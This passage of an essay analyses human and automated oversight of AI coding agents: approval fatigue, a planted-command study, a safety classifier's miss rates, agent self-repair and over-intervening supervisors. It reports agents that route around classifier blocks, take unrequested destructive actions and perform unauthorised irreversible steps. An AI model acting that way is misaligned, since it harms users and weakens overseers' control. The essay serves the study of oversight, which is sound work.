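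Plans also give users more to disagree with. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Users may reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39 per cent doesn't show that people check plans more carefully for danger.

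How users avoid prompts is better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules would allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust.

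Skipping the prompts can be sensible. If reading a command properly takes ten seconds and one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a programmer would read for about 28 hours, on average, to come across one dangerous command. That is too long for a practice project with a backup, but well worth it for a company's customer database.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt had not made clear what the command would do. Because the analysis covers only cases that went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

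### One dangerous command among many prompts

To find out how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers used the coding agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

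The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the remaining figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
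| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both, the number of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 937 to 943, or one extra catch for every 176 dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, people would have to answer about 176,000 prompts for each extra catch.

The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. The testers and the classifier therefore seem to have tended to miss the same commands, although one or two commands could explain the overlap if the study used only a few different ones. The overlap matters less than the testers' low catch rate. A reviewer who caught half of the classifier's misses would have raised the total to 995.

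About 17 per cent of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the vendor decided in advance when the command would appear, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

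The testers may also have learned that dangerous prompts were rare. After five harmless prompts, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one is dangerous is 1/7. After 50, it is 1/52, and the best criterion is 8.5 times as high as it was after five. The higher criterion could justify approving a doubtful command, but the evidence against a clearly dangerous one should be strong enough to meet either.

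### Poor sensitivity or a high criterion?

A catch rate of 13.6 per cent could come from poor sensitivity, a high criterion or both. To find out, we would need to know how often the same testers refused harmless commands, which Anthropic does not report. The table shows what three possible rates of refusing harmless commands would imply.

| Harmless commands refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Dangerous commands they would catch at a neutral criterion |
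|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 84% |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 | 65% |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 | 50% |

In the first row, the testers see the danger fairly well but need a stronger reason to act on it. In the last row, they refuse at random, so urging them to refuse more often would raise their refusal rate equally for harmless and dangerous commands. Real users' refusal rate of 3 per cent can't replace the missing figure, because those users are not the testers and refuse commands for many reasons.

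Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both kinds of refusal. In their study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an AI agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way that only earlier steps revealed. For example, a user might allow the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent might then ask to send a file it had built from the full invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the volunteers' answers.

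| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

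Better information made people more sensitive and readier to refuse. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best value of c here is zero, so every group refused too rarely, though the best-informed group came closest to zero. With only 20 people per group, the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that most prompts for single commands show only the raw command on one line. Sometimes nobody could recognize the danger from that line. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same clean-up command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project's own files define what it does. A reviewer who sees only the command can't distinguish the two cases, so their d′ for such a pair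 is zero.

Wu and colleagues' system first runs each command in an isolated environment, gives an AI reviewer a report of what happened, and undoes the changes if the reviewer rejects them. They tested it on 102 tasks with a hidden danger and a harmless version of each that used the same commands. Harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3 per cent under six existing systems, and the new system blocked only 1 per cent of the harmless versions. Such reports might also help people review commands, but the experiment included no human reviewers.

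### How much weight the tester study can bear

Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

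The testers were also working outside their own projects, so a destructive command would have done them little harm. Under the threshold rule, someone with little to lose needs more evidence before stepping in. Programmers might be more careful with their own code, and would know better which files matter. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a programmer with a deadline.

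The 1,053 answers give the average catch rate to within about two percentage points. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether some testers were consistently good reviewers or whether a near miss would have made them more careful. The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than an agent's real mistakes, because it checks whether the user has authorised each action. A command swapped in from outside probably had little to do with the tester's request, while real mistakes often resemble what the user asked for.

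These problems are unlikely to account for a gap as large as the one between 13.6 and 89 per cent. The classifier is probably a better reviewer than people who answer one routine prompt after another. But the study can't show how the classifier compares with a programmer who has to approve only a few important commands and reads each one carefully.

### A browser game with many more threats

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers over 40,000 plays of an online game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, players caught about two thirds of the threats, nearly five times the testers' rate.

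About 34 per cent of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew their job was to find them. The average play lasted about ten decisions, so players had little time to tire. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had other work to do and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

The difference in base rate could explain the gap without any difference in ability. A player who catches two thirds of the threats and refuses 20 per cent of the harmless commands has a d′ of 1.27 and a criterion of β = 1.3. If threats fall from 34 to 2 per cent of commands, the best criterion rises 25-fold. If she raised hers only sevenfold, to β = 9, she would catch 13.6 per cent of threats, even though she could recognise them as well as before.

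Two other experiments with frequent bad requests also produced higher catch rates than the tester study. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the shortest prompt refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of the actions that did.

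Yan also found that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules and then saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18. But they approved 67 per cent of the prompts about the seven excessive actions, compared with 40 per cent among people who were asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect, because the rule-writers saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask".

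Players of the game could also easily catch threats by refusing too many commands. About 35 per cent caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while refusing no more than one in five harmless commands. Players refused a routine command for clearing build files 45 per cent of the time. The game's author warns that the time pressure was artificial and that threats are much rarer in ordinary work.

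### The classifier's own errors

Auto mode is a form of selective automation. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, and sends riskier actions to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

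The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these error rates for the version of March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees' agents, but the miss rates come from 52 dangerous actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The miss rate was 5.7 per cent on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user.

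Suppose that ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. Over those 10,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 809 needless blocks and lets about one more dangerous action through. It is therefore worth having unless a missed dangerous action is more than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. A needless block usually requires only a retry, so losing an important database could easily be more than 780 times as bad. For a system with that risk, the quick filter alone might be the better rule.

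Anthropic later strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent in tests that the safety company Apollo Research designed to make it fail. Such classifiers can still be defeated. When Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this one on deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, it missed some actions that users had not authorised.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service. This advice is consistent with the tester study if people read a few important commands more carefully than their fifty-first routine one. It is also consistent with the threshold rule, because a smaller improvement in detection justifies a second review when a miss would do more harm.

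### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only those from users who had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

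These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose users ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would have been seriously harmful, so auto mode would have done slightly worse. A blocked attempt might also cause the system to flag a session, which would add harmless sessions to the flagged auto-mode sessions and lower the percentage that were seriously harmful.

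Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. Anthropic could remove both problems by assigning the mode at random and counting serious harm across all sessions.

### From approving to interrupting

As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

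Anthropic attributes this to experienced users changing how they supervise, in effect moving from in the loop to on the loop. But Claude Code's settings at the time required approval by default, so some new users may not have changed them yet. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who disliked handing over control may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

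Most interruptions are probably not attempts to prevent harm. The most common reason, in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much. The rise in interruptions shows that experienced users are still paying attention, but they may not be stepping in at the right moments. To judge that, researchers would also need to know in which turns the agent went wrong and the user let it continue.

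## Supervising an AI agent through a long task

An AI agent that compares prices on several websites or fills in a spreadsheet may take dozens of steps. A programmer approving single commands judges each one separately, but someone supervising a whole run also has to judge how the work is going. An early error may not matter, because the agent may notice and repair it. The supervisor also learns more with every step, so she can wait before deciding whether to step in. If she intervenes while the work is going well, she may spoil it, for example by sending the agent after a problem that doesn't exist.

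### A rule that allows for self-repair

Let p be the probability that the agent has made an error, r the probability that it will repair the error without help, L the loss if nobody repairs it, and c the cost of stepping in, including the supervisor's time and the interruption. If she leaves the agent alone, she loses p(1 − r)L on average. If she steps in and her correction works, she pays c whether or not there was an error. She should therefore step in when

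p(1 − r)L > c.

Suppose that p = 0.6, L = 20 and c = 5. If the agent repairs half of its errors (r = 0.5), the average loss from leaving it alone is 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6, which is more than c, so she should step in. If it repairs 60 per cent of them (r = 0.6), the average loss falls to 4.8, and she should wait. The threshold rule in the first section left out r, which is the same as assuming that the agent repairs none of its errors.

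The cost c should include any damage she might do by stepping in. When r = 0.5, 40 of every 100 such runs would have no error and the agent would repair its error in another 30, so 70 would end well without her. If stepping in ruins a tenth of those 70, it adds 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4 to c, which brings the total to 6.4, and she should wait in this case too.

### How often agents repair their own errors

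To use the rule, a supervisor needs an estimate of r. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed the web, edited documents and spreadsheets, or worked across several applications. Two AI models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every mark. Of the 1,403 errors found, the agents repaired 725, or 52 per cent, without help.

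| Model running the agent | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Repaired by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 304 | 588 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 339 | 343 | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 271 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | Web only | 273 | 201 | 33% |

The difference between the two Claude models was just as large on tasks where the first three models in the table all made errors, so easier tasks don't explain it. The difference is large enough to reverse the decision in the example above, because leaving the agent alone costs 6.5 with the older model's repair rate and 4.1 with the newer model's. A supervisor who learned her job with the older model would step in too often with the newer one. The low rate for GPT-5 is harder to interpret, because its tasks were different and its records contained no screenshots, so the researchers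 may have missed some repairs.

The median repair took two steps in the desktop and browser tasks and three in the web-only tasks, though the slowest took 78. For 553 of the repaired errors, the records include when the agent recognised the problem, usually about one step after making the error. This timing doesn't measure how soon a supervisor would see an error, and it leaves out the 678 errors that the agents never repaired and, in many cases, may never have noticed.

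The rule compares stepping in now with never stepping in, but because repairs are quick, the supervisor can also wait briefly and then decide. Suppose she is certain that an agent on a desktop task has made an error, with L = 20 and c = 5 as before. Agents repaired 55 per cent of errors in these tasks, at least half of them within two steps. The average loss is then 0.45 × 20 = 9 if she never steps in, and 5 if she steps in at once. If she waits two steps and steps in only if the error is still there, she will step in at most 73 per cent of the time, for an average loss of at most 3.6, plus any damage done by the delay. Waiting is therefore best if that damage is less than about 1.4, but it is a bad choice if the agent's next step is to send a payment. She also shouldn't wait much longer than two steps, because an error that has lasted that long has at most a 38 per cent chance of being repaired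 later.

Repairing an error doesn't guarantee that the task succeeds. Agents completed 60 per cent of tasks when they repaired every error, but only 18 per cent when they repaired some and 21 per cent when they repaired none. One remaining error can spoil the result, so a supervisor who sees an agent recover from one mistake shouldn't assume that the task will now succeed.

The supervisor does, however, have more reason to wait if the agent has already repaired an error of the same type. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76 per cent of later errors of the same type in the same run, compared with 48 per cent of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what worked the first time. Those errors may simply have been easier to repair, but that would also be a reason to wait.

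The researchers also trained a program to predict, from the last few steps before an error, whether the agent would repair it. Depending on the model, the program identified 59 to 75 per cent of the errors the agent would leave unrepaired, and about 70 per cent of its warnings were right. The researchers did not test whether stepping in after these warnings would improve the agents' work.

### When to take control and when to give it back

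Errors may also come in clusters. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may then mislead it again. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with an error rate that jumps after each error and then gradually falls. In simplified form,

error rate = μ + the sum of A × e^(−βt) over all past errors,

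where μ is the normal rate, A is the jump after an error, t is the time since that error and β sets how fast its effect fades. Suppose an agent normally makes one error in 100 steps, and each error adds four more per 100, an effect that halves every ten steps. Just after two errors in quick succession, the rate is nine per 100. After 20 steps without an error, it is down to three. A supervisor might take over at the first point and give control back at the second.

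The researchers looked for such clusters in two sets of agent records. In coding sessions that contained 52 errors, a model that used the timing of earlier errors predicted the timing of later ones better than a model that didn't. The improvement was equivalent to assigning each error about 21 per cent more probability. Using past errors also improved predictions of failures in 9,017 decisions from other tasks. The analysis was exploratory, and errors may have clustered only because some sessions were harder than others. If so, past errors would still be a useful warning, but correcting them would not prevent later ones.

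In the model, either a person directs the work with the AI's help, or the AI works alone at a lower cost. The decision rule sets how carefully the person checks the work and how urgently to switch control between them. It balances the quality of the work against the costs of running the project, checking and handing over, and a penalty for instability. Yan and colleagues trained this rule in a simulation and compared its score with those of alternatives, where scores closer to zero are better.

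| Rule | AI in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately the best possible, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned rule that uses the timing of past errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned rule that ignores their timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| No handovers | −98.1 | −96.0 |

When a person started in control, the rule that ignored timing did worse than never handing over. The best amount of human control depended heavily on how strongly errors triggered one another. When the AI started in control, the learned rule put the person in control for 46 per cent of the time at the standard setting, 1 per cent when this effect was half as strong and 74 per cent when it was one and a half times as strong. When the penalty for each handover was higher, whoever started in control kept it for longer.

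No people took part in the simulation. It assumes that checking weakens the link between one error and the next, and that the supervisor sees every error as soon as it happens.

### Defects that pass the checks

People often don't notice an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the study's automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

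Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they still rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5. The stakes were low, and one participant said they had put in less effort for that reason. But people who knowingly took a risk to save effort would probably have reported less confidence.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the required checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent to review its own work. But their targeted checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they misread the evidence. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

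Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it is real, people overreact to a single success, since a standard estimate of the agent's failure rate falls only from two thirds after one failure to a half after one failure and one success.

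### Displays of the agent's work

A better display might help people find such errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's standard display lists every step with explanations, summaries and screenshots.

The first study showed how easily people miss an error in such a list. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

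In the second study, people judged finished answers with the help of three shorter displays. They could still open the full list of steps.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Average time per answer, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

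People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake, because a plan can be sensible even if the agent carried out one of its steps badly. The list instead focused on whether the answer met each requirement and included the agent's assumptions, such as that the family didn't live in the state. Two participants used the assumptions to find errors. However, each display was used with different tasks, so the list may have done best partly because the errors in its tasks were easier to find.

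For the third study, the researchers built the list into the full display and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this version and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the standard one, but the reported averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. The small gain came from two correct answers that people rejected with the standard display.

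People who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds instead of 271. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the standard display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement contributed to this higher confidence. The tick appeared whenever the agent had recorded the requirement as met, even if the record was wrong. A person who treated the record and the tick as separate evidence would be counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists seem to have done with the chest X-rays.

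The failed checks in the programming study were more useful, because they tested the code itself instead of repeating the agent's account of it. But they could reveal only the errors they were designed to find. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a display could also show people which requirements no check has covered, though they haven't tested this.

### People and language models as tutors

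Participants in the programming and display studies mostly judged finished work, so the results are little evidence of when people step in during a task. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied timing by asking people and language models to teach a small language model that was solving brain teasers. Teachers saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once, by writing it a message. Twenty-five people did this for six puzzles each, and four language models did it for the same set of 30 puzzles.

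| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average point at which they stepped in | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded alone | 37% | 72% |

People stepped in later and less often than the models, and were less likely to give away most of the solution. The student would have failed 24 of the 30 puzzles without help, so the models' behaviour was not necessarily the mistake that the paper's title suggests. Assuming each puzzle came up equally often, people offered help on about 83 per cent of those 24 and the models on nearly all of them. Under the threshold rule, a teacher who knew how often the student failed should help at once, unless a needless hint is more than four times as bad as leaving the student to fail.

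A needless hint might be that bad if the aim is for the student to learn. Tests with a simulated student can't measure how much learning a real student would lose by not working out the answer. Earlier help from the models did not reliably improve the simulated student's answers to related problems.

Another 25 people read the student's whole solution before deciding whether to step in. They still stepped in on 40 per cent of the puzzles the student had solved, while models with the same information stepped in on none. But four of the people's 12 messages on these puzzles praised or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a flawed step in the solution. We therefore can't count every intervention after a correct answer as an error.

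None of these studies measured people against an optimal rule. Dissanayake and colleagues counted fixed defects, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted correct judgements, and Teo and colleagues compared people with models. Teachers who saw the whole solution had more information than a supervisor has during a run, so their choices don't show what a supervisor should do with less information. It is still unknown whether people who supervise long agent tasks step in too late. To find out, researchers could save a run at the point where a person stepped in and continue it with and without that person's help, as Jiang, Sikka and colleagues did with the tunnel robot.

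### Automated supervisors that step in too often

Researchers already use replays to score automated supervisors. Teo and colleagues replayed the student's recorded reasoning to each language model, inserted the model's message and let the student continue. The score is the share of answers that changed from wrong to right minus the share that changed from right to wrong. Across mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers, 25.5 per cent of answers changed from wrong to right and 5.4 per cent from right to wrong, a net gain of 20 percentage points. When the models saw the whole solution first, only 1.2 per cent changed from right to wrong and the net gain rose to 30 points. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, because the student doesn't always give the same answer to the same problem.

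An automated supervisor can also do more harm than good. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a controller that selects the kind of step an agent takes next: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. To train it, they saved 1,036 points from an agent's runs, tried every permitted kind of step from each, and recorded whether the task succeeded, how much interaction it took and whether the agent did something irreversible without authorisation.

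When the controller stayed active throughout a task, it overrode the agent at 93 per cent of decision points, and the agent's benchmark score fell by 0.071. The scores from two runs without the controller differed by less than 0.01. The researchers then added a stopping rule, under which the controller withdraws after making the same choice three times in a row and the agent finishes alone. Overrides fell to 23 per cent of decision points, and the score rose to 0.034 above that of the unsupervised agent.

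The training data may explain why constant intervention did harm. Each trial measured the effect of a single override, after which the agent continued by itself, so the controller was never trained on successive overrides. The researchers also varied how many identical choices the controller could make before withdrawing, and tested it on types of task they had not used in training.

| Identical choices before the controller withdraws | Decision points overridden | Change in the agent's score |
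|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | +0.036 |
| 3 | 20% | +0.023 |
| 4 | 32% | +0.004 |
| 5 | 42% | −0.007 |

The controller may have succeeded more because it intervened sparingly than because it chose the right moments. Liu and colleagues could not show that it did better than a fixed schedule that intervened about as often. Although the score rose, unauthorised irreversible actions became more common in every test of the stopping rule for which they report the figures. Someone who cares mainly about preventing such actions would have been better off without the controller.

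Replays can also be misleading if researchers run each one only once. When Liu and colleagues repeated the trials three times, the best kind of step changed at 345 of 725 saved points. To score a person's or a controller's interventions fairly, researchers would need to replay each decision several times and average the results.
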